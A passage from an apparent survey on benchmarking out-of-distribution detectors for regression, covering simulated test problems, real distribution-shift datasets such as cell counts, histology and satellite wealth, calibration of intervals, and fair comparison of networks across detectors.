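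Noise doesn't explain every low result. With the usual inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Friedman formula gives a signal variance of about 23.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the inputs explain 96% of the outcome's variance, and the best possible AUROC is close to 1. The detectors' AUROCs of about 0.7 would then reflect the difficulty of finding a curved boundary in several dimensions from a limited number of rows. For real datasets, the best possible AUROC can only be estimated. A designer can do this by training a classifier on rows from both sides of the threshold to predict which side each falls on. The classifier's AUROC on held-out rows is a lower estimate of the best possible, and a benchmark should report it beside the detectors' results.

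Withholding by outcome also changes the relation between inputs and outcomes in the training data. In the example above, rows with $x=1$ have an average outcome of 1, but only those with $y<0$ stay in training, and their average is −0.53. A predictor trained on them learns to predict −0.53 at $x=1$, even though that input appears in training. Large errors on the OOD rows are therefore partly caused by the split, and they don't show that the inputs were unfamiliar.

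Splitting by a hidden column similarly limits how well a detector can do. Canevaro and colleagues also use a classification benchmark built from intensive-care patients' records. Its ID set contains patients older than 70, and its designers removed the age column. A detector can recognise younger patients only as far as the other measurements reveal age. Removing the column prevents the detector from reading the ID or OOD label directly from age, and the same step could work in a gap split.

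### Toy problems with known answers

In a simulated problem, the designer knows the true distribution and can plot how a good detector should behave. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package with three such problems. In the first, the training points form two groups along a line, and in the second, they surround a distorted circle. The outcome in both depends only on the position along the curve. The third problem has ten features, nine normally distributed and one constant, and any change in the constant feature makes an input OOD. The package plots each detector's confidence next to that of a reference detector.

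| Detector | Line | Circle | Constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the data | Blurred | Accepts the empty middle | Fails |
| Mahalanobis distance, which fits one normal distribution | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Local outlier factor, which compares local densities | Works, but rejects the gap between the groups | Works | Partly fails |
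| Gaussian process, which models uncertainty from the distances to training points | Works | Works | Works on a subsample |

The Gaussian process did best of these four, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. Krumbiegel and colleagues also tested autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, and used the reconstruction error as the score. For the circle, compressing to a single number was too severe, and compressing to two or eight numbers gave much better results.

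The reference detector depends on a choice about which points to label out-of-distribution. On the line, it accepts the gap between the two groups because a model may be able to interpolate there. Krumbiegel and colleagues therefore call the local outlier factor too conservative for rejecting the gap, but that rejection would count as correct on a gap split. They say their reference is only one possible ideal.

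Comparing each feature with its training range solves the constant-feature test perfectly, because that feature's minimum and maximum are equal. The result for Mahalanobis distance can depend on how the code handles the covariance matrix, which has no inverse if a feature never varies. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to the constant feature, which is the only one that matters. Adding a tiny number to the matrix's diagonal gives that feature an enormous weight, and the detector works. Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute the failure of Mahalanobis distance to the number of dimensions, but the choice of inverse could also produce it.

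Canevaro and colleagues used a toy problem to show a fault in their own detector. Each of its curves covers only one feature, so it should miss inputs whose feature values each appear in the training data but never together. They trained it on points that form an L, and it missed such inputs as expected. Splitting the training points into two groups, with a separate network for each, fixed the problem. They explain the improvement from 0.521 to 0.694 on the Friedman data the same way, since the Friedman outcome depends on features jointly.

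Simulations without an outcome are less informative for regression. *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations* (2023) draws ID and OOD inputs from two multivariate normal distributions with different means and variances and reports satisfactory detection. A designer can compute the best possible AUROC from the two densities and report how close each detector comes to it. But testing whether a score tracks the error also requires a true function. If the outcome is a weighted sum of known functions plus noise, least squares gives the exact standard error of the fit at any input, as it did for the straight line in the section on definitions. The designer can then compare a detector's score with the uncertainty of a model that has the correct form.

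### Graded severity and debugging

A rule has a dial that real data lack. Moving every feature by four standard deviations puts the test at one end of the dial, where crude detectors are already near-perfect. Smaller steps are more informative. If independent standard normal features all move up by a constant, the AUROCs of two crude scores are:

| Shift, in standard deviations | One feature | Average of ten features |
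|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ten features, most of the useful range of shifts lies below one standard deviation. A plot of AUROC against the size of the shift shows where each detector begins to respond, and including the crude scores shows whether the detectors' added complexity helps. The intensive-care benchmark also varies the size of the shift. It multiplies one feature by a chosen factor and repeats each test 100 times with different features, because changes to some features are much easier to detect than changes to others.

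A rule can also gradually change the relations between features while leaving each feature's own distribution the same. Krumbiegel and colleagues tested an autoencoder this way on simulated data about aerosol particles. They fitted a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the training data, then moved in steps towards one in which all features are independent. If the features are standardised, each has the same mean and spread at both ends, so neither a range check nor the average of the features would reveal the change. The autoencoder's AUROC was 1 when the features were fully independent, and only the intermediate steps could distinguish it from a better or worse detector.

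Rule-made sets are also good for finding bugs, since the right answer is known and a test takes seconds. An AUROC near 0 on rows moved by four standard deviations almost certainly means that the sign of the score is reversed. If a detector misses those rows altogether, an earlier step may have clipped the features to their training range. If it fails on a gap but succeeds on a box, its score probably measures only distance from the centre.

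These tests don't establish which detector to deploy. Distance from the centre has an AUROC of 0.98 on the box and a little over 0.4 on the gap with the same ten features, so the choice of rule largely determines how detectors rank. A new hospital or sensor may move a few features slightly, break some correlations and change the noise in the outcome at once, in proportions that no designer would have guessed. Detectors need to be tested on data in which such a change really happened.

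## Test sets taken from real changes of place, time or source

A change of hospital, season or country alters many features of the data at once, in combinations that occur in practice. If someone has measured the outcomes after the change, a benchmark can compute the error measures as well as AUROC. But the designer doesn't control the change, and may not know what it consisted of or whether it was large enough to test a detector.

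### Eight tasks and twelve datasets

The most extensive regression benchmark of this kind, published by Gustafsson and colleagues in 2023, has eight tasks, each with 64 × 64 pixel images as inputs and a single number as the outcome. Two of the tasks use computer-generated images. Each of these two tasks has an unshifted version and two versions with a withheld range of outcomes, so the benchmark has twelve datasets in total.

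| Dataset | Outcome | Training images | Test images | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Number of cells in a microscope image | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Cells-Tails | Same | 10,000 | 10,000 | Training has 51–150 cells, test 1–200 |
| Cells-Gap | Same | 10,000 | 10,000 | Training omits 50–150 cells |
| ChairAngle | Angle of a chair, 0–90° | 17,640 | 11,225 | None |
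| ChairAngle-Tails | Same | 11,760 | 11,225 | Training has only 15–75° |
| ChairAngle-Gap | Same | 11,760 | 11,225 | Training omits 30–60° |
| AssetWealth | Wealth index of an area seen by satellite | 9,797 | 3,963 | Different African countries |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left ventricle | 7,460 | 1,276 | Contracted hearts in training, relaxed hearts in test |
| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour pixels in a slice of a brain scan | 20,614 | 6,252 | Random split by scan |
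| SkinLesionPixels | Lesion pixels in a skin photograph | 6,592 | 2,259 | Austria in training, Australia in test |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Pixels that show cell nuclei in stained tissue | 10,808 | 2,267 | Different institutions and staining procedures |
| AerialBuildingPixels | Building pixels in an aerial photograph | 11,184 | 3,890 | Austin and Chicago in training, rural Austria in test |

Each dataset also has a validation set from the same source as the training images. In the synthetic datasets with a withheld range, the test set includes outcomes from both inside and outside that range. In the real datasets other than BrainTumourPixels, every test image comes from the new source.

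### Ten methods with the same calibration

Five of the ten methods give a prediction and an interval for every image. Conformal prediction puts an interval around an ordinary prediction, with a fixed width set from the errors on the validation images. The other four are quantile regression, a Gaussian network, an ensemble of five ordinary networks and an ensemble of five Gaussian networks. The remaining five can withhold a prediction. Three combine the Gaussian network with one of three scores, based on mixture density, neighbour distance or predicted variance. The last two combine the Gaussian ensemble with mixture density or disagreement. All ten use a ResNet34 backbone.

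Gustafsson and colleagues then adjust the intervals so that all methods start from the same point. For each validation image, they compute how far the true outcome $y$ lies outside the interval from $L(x)$ to $U(x)$:

$$e=\max\bigl(L(x)-y,\;y-U(x)\bigr)$$

This is negative if the outcome lies inside the interval. They take the 90% quantile of these values, $q$, and replace each interval with one from $L(x)-q$ to $U(x)+q$. For example, if $q$ is 5 cells, every interval grows by 5 cells at both ends, and if $q$ is negative, every interval shrinks. Interval coverage on the validation images is then 90% for every method. Methods that can refuse to predict do so when the score exceeds its 95% quantile on the same images.

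If the test images resembled the validation images, interval coverage would stay near 90% and the prediction rate near 0.95. On the unshifted Cells and ChairAngle datasets, the five methods that always answer had interval coverage between 89.9% and 91.2%. On Cells-Tails, their coverage was 50% to 59%, and none of the five reached 90% on any real dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues also built three steps between Cells and Cells-Tails, and interval coverage fell as the shift grew.

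### Rejection by feature density

The central result is the comparison of the Gaussian network with and without rejection by mixture density. The last column below is not in the paper. It is calculated from the other three columns and is approximate because those are averages over five trained networks.

| Dataset | Interval coverage, all images | Interval coverage, answered images | Prediction rate | Interval coverage, refused images |
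|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 0.54 | 14% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% | 0.49 | 44% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 90% | 0.66 | 9% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% | 0.65 | 29% |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 85% | 0.94 | 76% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% | 0.71 | 68% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 88% | 0.97 | 51% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% | 0.85 | 66% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% | 0.91 | 52% |
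| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% | 0.65 | 57% |

Rejection works almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets. If outcomes are spread evenly over their range, the training set covers the outcomes of about 50% of the Cells-Tails test images and 67% of the ChairAngle-Tails test images. The prediction rates of 0.54 and 0.66 are close to these shares, so the detector rejects roughly the images whose outcomes were withheld from training. The remaining images resemble the validation images, for which calibration had set interval coverage to 90%.

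On the real datasets, rejection improves interval coverage by at most seven percentage points. On VentricularVolume, coverage rises from 73% to 75%, which is less than the standard deviation among the trained networks, about six points before rejection and five after.

These gains are small for two different reasons. On HistologyNucleiPixels, the detector refuses only 9% of the images, although 41% of the intervals miss. Even if every refused image had been a miss, interval coverage would have risen only to 65%. On VentricularVolume, the detector refuses 29% of the images and 27% of the intervals miss, so it could have removed every miss by refusing the right images. But the intervals for the images it refused missed only slightly more often than the rest. A lower threshold might help on HistologyNucleiPixels, but VentricularVolume needs a better score.

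The other scores did no better overall. With predicted variance, interval coverage was 69% on Cells-Tails, at a prediction rate of 0.69, and 75% on VentricularVolume. Neighbour distance performed similarly to mixture density on the synthetic datasets, but it reduced interval coverage on AerialBuildingPixels from 70% to 65%. By the same arithmetic as in the table, the intervals for the images it refused contained the true outcome about 95% of the time, possibly because rural scenes with very few buildings look unlike Austin and Chicago but their building pixels are easy to count. Refusing such scenes would be correct under the density rule but wrong under the error rule.

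### Possible reasons for the contrast

Gustafsson and colleagues say the reason for the gap between synthetic and real data is unclear. They suggest real images may need better density models than a mixture fitted to features. They tried two and eight clouds in the mixture instead of four, five and twenty neighbours instead of ten, a different distance measure, and a constraint meant to make the network's features more sensitive to changes in the input. None of these changes helped consistently, but all are variations on the same simple scores, so a much better density model could still close the gap.

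The make-up of the test sets explains part of the contrast. Cells-Tails contains some familiar images, which remain after a detector rejects all the unfamiliar ones, whereas rejecting every unfamiliar image in VentricularVolume would leave none. Adding familiar images to VentricularVolume would still not improve the result much. Suppose half the test images showed contracted hearts, which are familiar, and the detector accepted 95% of these with 90% interval coverage. Rejection would then raise overall interval coverage from about 82% to only 84%, because the detector would still accept most of the relaxed hearts.

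The kind of shift probably matters more. In the synthetic datasets, the unfamiliar images differ from the training images only in the outcome, and a network that predicts the outcome has to encode it in its features. An image with 190 cells therefore tends to produce features outside the range produced by images with up to 150. Skin photographs from another country differ in equipment and skin type, which the network may have learned to ignore. VentricularVolume does shift the outcome, but a large heart can hold as much blood when contracted as a small heart holds when relaxed, so many test volumes could lie inside the training range.

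The relation between image and outcome may also have changed. The outcomes in four of the real datasets are pixel counts from outlines that people drew or checked, and people at two institutions may draw the edge of a nucleus differently. No score computed from the images could detect this difference. The problem can't arise in the synthetic datasets, because the exact count or angle is available from the software that generated the images.

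On HistologyNucleiPixels, fixed-width conformal prediction had 84% interval coverage and the Gaussian network had 59%, even though the Gaussian intervals were wider on average on the validation images and the two predictors had similar errors there. The most likely cause is that the network predicted too little variance for tissue with unfamiliar staining. A score based on predicted variance would then mark the worst images as safe, and this score rejected only about 0.1% of them.

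### Later uses of the same images

These results date from 2023 and come from one type of backbone. Later papers have reused the images for other purposes. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the ResNet34 and studies how to separate noise in the outcome from uncertainty about the model. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses SkinLesionPixels, HistologyNucleiPixels and the satellite wealth data, but with random samples of 1,000 training and 250 test images.

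Fichera and colleagues feed a Gaussian process fixed features from either large pretrained networks or a scattering transform, which is a sequence of untrained, hand-designed filters. They compare this approach with an ensemble of five small networks trained directly on the images. On the histology images, the scattering features gave a root-mean-square error of 392 pixels and a negative log-likelihood of 0.82, where lower is better. The ensemble's figures were 475 and 11.00. On the wealth data, the ensemble and the scattering features had similar errors (0.63 and 0.64), but the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was again far worse, at 7.77 against 1.06.

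The comparison changes both the features and the uncertainty method. A further test on the skin images separates the two by using scattering features throughout. An ensemble of small networks had a slightly lower error than the best Gaussian process (512 pixels against 542) but a much worse negative log-likelihood (18.6 against 1.37). The overconfidence therefore came mostly from the ensemble, at least with 1,000 training images. The skin data are also hard for all the methods. A trivial baseline that gave every image an interval of the same width had a negative log-likelihood of 1.52, better than Gaussian processes on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network (1.80 and 1.87 for its two sizes).

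Neither paper repeats the rejection experiment, so it is still unknown whether density scores would work on the real datasets with features from a large pretrained network. Repeating the VentricularVolume and HistologyNucleiPixels tests with such features would be an easy way to find out.

### Other regression datasets with recorded shifts

The *Shifts* benchmark of Malinin and colleagues has much larger datasets. Its weather task has about ten million records, and models predict temperature from meteorological measurements. The training records come from tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted records come from later months and from snowy and polar regions. Its vehicle task has 600,000 traffic scenes, and models predict a path over the next few seconds. The training scenes come from dry weather in Moscow, and the shifted scenes add other cities and precipitation. *Evaluating Predictive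 Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) uses the weather records to propose further measures for regression.

The weather data suit detectors for tabular data, and the split by time and climate resembles a plausible deployment. The vehicle data are harder to interpret. As an earlier section reported, ensemble uncertainty separated shifted from familiar scenes with an AUROC of only 0.52. Either the score doesn't detect the change of city, or traffic in the new city differs little in ways that affect the predictor. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that *Shifts* doesn't check calibration and tests only ensemble-based uncertainty, so it doesn't show how feature scores perform on these tasks.

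PovertyMap is the source of the AssetWealth images and the only regression task in WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with real shifts. The task is to predict an index of household assets from eight-channel satellite images of 23 African countries. The training and test countries don't overlap. WILDS scores only the predictions, not out-of-distribution detection. The original images measure 224 × 224 pixels, so testing a detector on the 64 × 64 versions doesn't show how well it would work at full resolution.

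*Wild-Tab* (2023) collects three large tabular regression datasets from fields such as weather prediction and power consumption. It measures how much worse ordinary training does on shifted rows and whether special training methods reduce that gap. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) does the same for models that predict molecular properties. Even its best model had an average error three times as large on OOD molecules as on ID ones. Both benchmarks compare predictors and already include the outcomes, so a designer who wants to compare detectors only has to add the detectors' scores.

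*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests 12 ways of making 95% intervals on seven tabular engineering datasets. Five of them test on a range of one input that was withheld from training, such as concrete older than 28 days, and a sixth tests on simulated turbofan engines with a new kind of fault. The seventh comes from a real deployment, in which an inexpensive air sensor stood beside a reference instrument on an Italian road for about a year. The task is to predict the reference instrument's carbon monoxide reading. The training data come from the hours before 1 December 2004, and the test set has 2,573 hours after that date.

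Each table has an unshifted test set and two test sets with different degrees of shift. On the unshifted sets, the conformal methods had interval coverage of at least 94.6% on every table. Under the larger shift, average interval coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a prediction. The twelfth method can reject inputs, and it rejected 85% of them on average. It rejected 98% on the five tables with a withheld range, which implies that it rejected only about half on the engine and sensor tables.

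Lawal and colleagues explain some of the failures by noting that models made of decision trees give constant predictions and intervals beyond the edge of the training data. If interval width is the score, inputs slightly beyond the edge get the same value as inputs far beyond it. Ensembles made their intervals too narrow but ranked their errors roughly correctly, so their interval width could still be a good score for selective prediction.

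The sensor data are useful for showing the limits of a detector. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter values fall outside the training range, so a range check flags almost nothing. But cold weather and ageing change the relation between the sensor's signal and the true concentration. A detector can pick up the increase in cold hours, but it can't detect that the same signal now corresponds to a different concentration.

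### Inputs from an unrelated dataset

At the other extreme, a designer can take inputs from a dataset unrelated to the task, such as landscape photos for an age predictor. This is common in work on classifiers because it needs no new measurements. But the borrowed inputs have no true outcome, so the designer can't use measures based on prediction error.

Test images borrowed from an unrelated dataset are usually so easy to detect that adequate detectors score about as well as good ones. Heart ultrasound images are mostly grey on black, for example, so colour alone would identify holiday photographs. Differences in file format or resizing can also reveal which dataset an image came from. A designer should therefore crop, resize and convert the colour of the borrowed images in the same way as the training images, and report how well a simple score such as average brightness tells the two apart.

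Unrelated inputs are still worth including as a minimum requirement. Hospitals sometimes send the wrong kind of file to a system, and a detector that accepts a landscape as a heart scan isn't ready for subtler changes. Some detectors fail this test, including the three that had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.64 on an age predictor. But an average over easy and hard OOD sets can hide poor results on the hard ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on landscapes and 0.55 on scans from a new hospital would average 0.77, even though it does little better than chance on the scans.

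### Starting with an unshifted control

Test data from a new source may have no distribution shift. BrainTumourPixels appears in the benchmark beside the data from new countries and hospitals, but Gustafsson and colleagues divided its 484 brain scans at random, so the training and test scans come from the same distribution. The five methods that always give a prediction had interval coverage of 87% to 89%, and the mixture density method rejected fewer than 3% of the test images, compared with 5% of the validation images. Good methods should give results like these on familiar data. If a benchmark labelled the test images OOD, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as random guessing.

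Interval coverage below 90% may be due to chance here rather than a small shift. The 6,252 images are slices from roughly 95 scans, and neighbouring slices are very similar. The standard error would be only about 0.4 points if the images were independent, but about three points if all slices from a scan succeeded or failed together, which is enough to account for the whole difference. The number of patients, engines or countries is often a better guide to the precision of a result than the number of rows.

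To reveal such cases, the designer sets aside some units from the original source as a control, keeps them out of training and calibration, and runs every detector on them. The real datasets in this benchmark have no such control. The benchmark uses their validation images to set both the interval widths and the refusal thresholds, so 90% interval coverage on those images is guaranteed and can't confirm that a method works. The control should consist of whole units, which is why Lawal and colleagues keep all the readings from one engine on the same side of a split.

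### Telling the two sets apart with a classifier

A designer can test whether the inputs have changed by training a classifier to tell familiar inputs from supposedly shifted ones. The designer trains it on half of the units from each set and computes the AUROC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means this classifier found no difference. A value near 1 means the sets are easy to tell apart, though the reason could be trivial, such as a logo in the corner of every scan from one hospital. Repeating the procedure with the control in place of the shifted set should give about 0.5. If it doesn't, the control is not a random sample of the original source.

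The classifier also shows how far the sets overlap. If $c(x)$ is its estimated probability that input $x$ comes from the test set, then the ratio of the two densities is approximately

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\approx\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of inputs from each set. Lawal and colleagues use such weights to compute an effective sample size for the familiar inputs held back for calibration:

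$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w(x_j)\right)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}$$

If 100 inputs have equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one input has a weight of 99 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is about 4, so very little of the familiar data resembles the test data.

Their method that can abstain uses the same weights. It finds the width of an interval from a weighted 95% quantile of the calibration errors, counting the new input's own weight in the total. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval is wide enough, and the method abstains. This amounts to an OOD detector with the density ratio as its score. Unlike the detectors in the first section, it needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs in advance.

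The classifier, like a detector, can't pick up a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the 30% rise in house prices. A high AUROC doesn't show that the predictor will do badly, because it may come from differences that don't affect the predictions.

### Distances in feature space

Feature distances can show whether the test inputs differ from the training data in the predictor's own representation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to more than 700 supposed OOD tasks. The data came from three databases of computed crystal properties, each with between 76,000 and about a million entries, and the main outcome was formation energy. Each task removed one group of materials from training, such as all compounds that contain magnesium or all crystals with a certain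 symmetry, and used that group as the test set.

Most of the tasks were easy. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variance on 85% of the tasks, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so on 68%. Tasks that left out a symmetry group were even easier, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry, so nearly identical crystals remain in the training set.

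To find out why, they compressed the features to two dimensions and estimated the density of the training materials around each test material. If that density was below a fixed threshold, they counted the test material as outside the training domain.

| Materials left out of training | Share of test materials inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
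| Containing hydrogen | 13% |
| Containing any element from the fifth period | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |

The predictions were good inside the domain even for the hard tasks. For oxygen, the model explained over 90% of the variance inside the domain and almost none outside it. Li and colleagues found that the error on the supposedly new group of materials with five or more elements was lower than on familiar test materials, although earlier work had used this task as evidence that large models extrapolate in surprising ways.

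How the inputs are represented also affects the result, so the same test set can be familiar to one predictor and unfamiliar to another. Models that describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity can place an unseen element between known ones. A language model that reads each element's name as a separate symbol starts without this information, and it did worst on most of the tasks that left out an element.

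If the designer of a benchmark uses this check to keep only test inputs with low feature density, detectors that score by feature density have an unfair advantage, because those are the inputs they flag. Features that lose important details will also make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. It is safer to keep the whole test set with its source labels, compute the check with a backbone that none of the detectors uses, and report what share of the inputs lies outside the domain.

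### The rise in the predictor's error

If true outcomes are available, comparing the predictor's error on the shifted set with its error on the control shows whether the change matters for the task. Gustafsson and colleagues used the validation set as the control and found that datasets with a larger rise in mean absolute error generally had worse interval coverage, with HistologyNucleiPixels the clear exception. Lawal and colleagues also found that the two were related, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Geography is a less reliable guide to whether a change matters. In the aerial task, with networks trained on Austin and Chicago, interval coverage showed no clear trend when Vienna or Kitsap County in Washington State replaced rural Austria, although either replacement might have been expected to make the task easier.

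The rise in error depends on the predictor's training. For compounds containing hydrogen, Li and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million other materials made the error five times as large. The test compounds were the same, so the larger error didn't come from a change in the test inputs. The error can also rise because the outcomes are larger or noisier, as might happen with heart volumes, which grow when the heart relaxes. Dividing the error by that of a constant prediction, such as the test set's mean outcome, helps to reveal this.

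Density ratios can help to separate a change in the inputs from a change in the relation. Let $e_i$ be the predictor's errors on the control. If only the inputs changed, the expected error on the shifted set is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,e_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Suppose a price model has a mean error of $2,000 on small houses and $6,000 on large ones. If 20% of the houses in the control are large, the overall error is $2,800. If 80% are large in the shifted set and the error for each size stays the same, the overall error rises to $5,200. An observed error near $5,200 is therefore consistent with a change in the mix of houses alone, while an error of $12,000 suggests that the relation between houses and prices has changed too. The calculation works only where the sets overlap, because the control can't be used to estimate errors on kinds of input it lacks. It would suit the winter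 sensor data, where it could estimate how much of the extra error no detector could have predicted from the sensor's readings.

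## Matching predictors and architectures across detectors

Two detectors tested on the same inputs may use different networks. Most detection scores depend on a network's features or outputs, so a higher AUROC can come from a better score or from a network that suits that score.

A classification experiment in *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations* shows the problem. The paper proposes a score called ARHT, a standardised distance between an input's features and the average features of the training set. It recommends computing ARHT on a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. It tests ARHT and other scores on both an ordinary and a Bayesian version of LeNet, a small image classifier. The ID images come from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

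| Score | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.802 | 0.825 |
| Differential entropy | 0.796 | 0.662 |
| ARHT without the standardisation | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| ARHT | 0.791 | 0.826 |

Switching from the ordinary network to the Bayesian one raises ARHT's AUROC by 0.036 and that of the largest class probability by 0.038. ARHT leads entropy by less than 0.002 on the Bayesian network and trails it on the ordinary one. Someone who compared ARHT on the Bayesian network with entropy on the ordinary one would see a gain of 0.024, almost all of it due to the network.

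Two regression networks can differ in this way even if they make identical predictions. The head computes $f(x)=w^\top g(x)+b$ from the features $g(x)$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$w^\top g(x)+b=(A^{-\top}w)^\top (A\,g(x))+b$$

so a network with features $A\,g(x)$ and a suitably adjusted head gives the same output for every input. Distances between feature vectors do change. Suppose input P differs from the only training vector by (1, 0) and input Q by (0, 2), so Q is farther away. If we triple the first feature and divide its weight in the head by three, P is at distance 3 and Q still at 2. The predictions are unchanged, but the two inputs have swapped places. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix avoids this particular problem, because it rescales the features itself.

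Real classifiers show similar reversals at nearly equal accuracy. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of data augmentation. The network trained on images with patches blanked out reached 89.3% accuracy, and the one trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, reached 89.4%. With SVHN as the OOD set, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.877 on the first network and 0.291 on the second, while neighbour distance had 0.612 and 0.844.

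### What a benchmark can hold equal

A designer might want to equalise the trained weights, architecture, number of parameters, training compute, compute per prediction and ID error. These can't all be equal if the comparison includes an ensemble or a method with its own training procedure.

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares such systems on CIFAR-10, building all of them from the same Wide ResNet. SNGP limits how much the network's layers can stretch or shrink distances between inputs and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The paper introduces the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), which adds a narrow layer before the output and learns a codebook, a small set of prototypes that summarise the training features. DAB's score is the distance from the codebook, and its loss is lower when features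 lie close to the codebook. The OOD images in the last column come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

| System | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 36.48 million | 96.2% | 0.892 |
| Ensemble of five | 182.40 million | 96.6% | 0.916 |
| SNGP | 36.48 million | 95.9% | 0.908 |
| DAB | 36.50 million | 95.9% | 0.922 |

The ordinary network, SNGP and DAB have almost the same number of parameters, but they can't share weights because each has its own training procedure. Their errors differ too. Bringing DAB's error down to the ordinary network's might take a larger backbone or longer training, and then the parameters or compute would no longer match. Each member of the ensemble has the same architecture as the single network, but the ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run. Shrinking the members would equalise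 the compute but change the architecture and probably the error.

For regression with squared error, the conflict between matching an ensemble's members and matching its error is exact. If $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the members' predictions $f_1(x),\dots,f_M(x)$, then

$$(\bar f(x)-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i(x)-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i(x)-\bar f(x))^2$$

The last term is the disagreement score from the first section. Suppose five members predict ages of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 for someone who is 37. Their average squared error is 17 and their disagreement is 8, so the squared error of the mean prediction is 9. If the members are on average as accurate as the single network, the ensemble's mean squared error is lower than the network's by the average disagreement score. The two errors could be equal only if the members never disagreed, and then the score would be useless for detection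 because it would be zero for every input.

A benchmark therefore has to choose what to hold equal in each comparison and report the rest.

### Post-hoc detectors

Post-hoc detectors should all use the same predictor weights. The designer trains the predictor once per seed, saves its features and predictions for every input, and runs every detector on those files. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the detectors. The joint likelihood needs the same treatment, even though it uses only the predictor's output. Raonić and colleagues tested four network designs and found that a higher likelihood could go with a higher error.

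If predicted variance is one of the scores, the shared network has to be Gaussian, as in the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues. A designer can also run neighbour distance on an ordinary network to see whether the Gaussian loss has changed the features.

Even when detectors use identical weights, one may not consistently beat the others. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-34 classifiers with one standard procedure and compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The detectors included the largest class probability, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and ODIN, which rescales the class probabilities and slightly perturbs the input. No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on all the data, but on only 3 when they were trained on a tenth of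 it.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Small regression tables make the problem worse. The yacht dataset has only 308 rows, so the sample covariance matrix of a 512-entry feature vector has no inverse. However, reducing the training set also changes the network. Training the network on all the rows and fitting only the detector on a tenth of them would separate the two effects.

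### Methods that retrain the network

Methods that need their own loss or layer constraints should use the same backbone, training data and tuning budget (the number of settings tried and the compute used). The benchmark should report in-distribution error, in the units of the outcome, next to AUROC. If a new loss raises an age model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 but raises its mean error on in-distribution faces from four years to five, many users would prefer the old model.

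It also helps to run one common score, such as neighbour distance, on every retrained network. If neighbour distance improves as much as the method's own score, the new training produced better features and the new score added little. The comparison of ARHT on two networks uses the same design.

Evidence from classification suggests that a large gap in ID error makes a comparison unfair. *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations* finds that AUROC rises steadily with training accuracy as a LeNet trains on CIFAR-10. This is a single plotted example, and other properties of the network also change during training. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes a larger study by Krumpl and co-authors, with 56 versions of a ResNet-50 and 21 post-hoc detectors. Average AUROC rose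 with accuracy up to the level reached by the standard training recipe, then fell slightly for more accurate networks trained with strong regularisation, including MixUp.

A badly trained network thus makes a detector perform worse, but well-trained networks with the same accuracy can still differ in how well they support detection. The link between accuracy and detection performance might be even weaker in regression, because a network can lower its error by discarding details that a detector needs.

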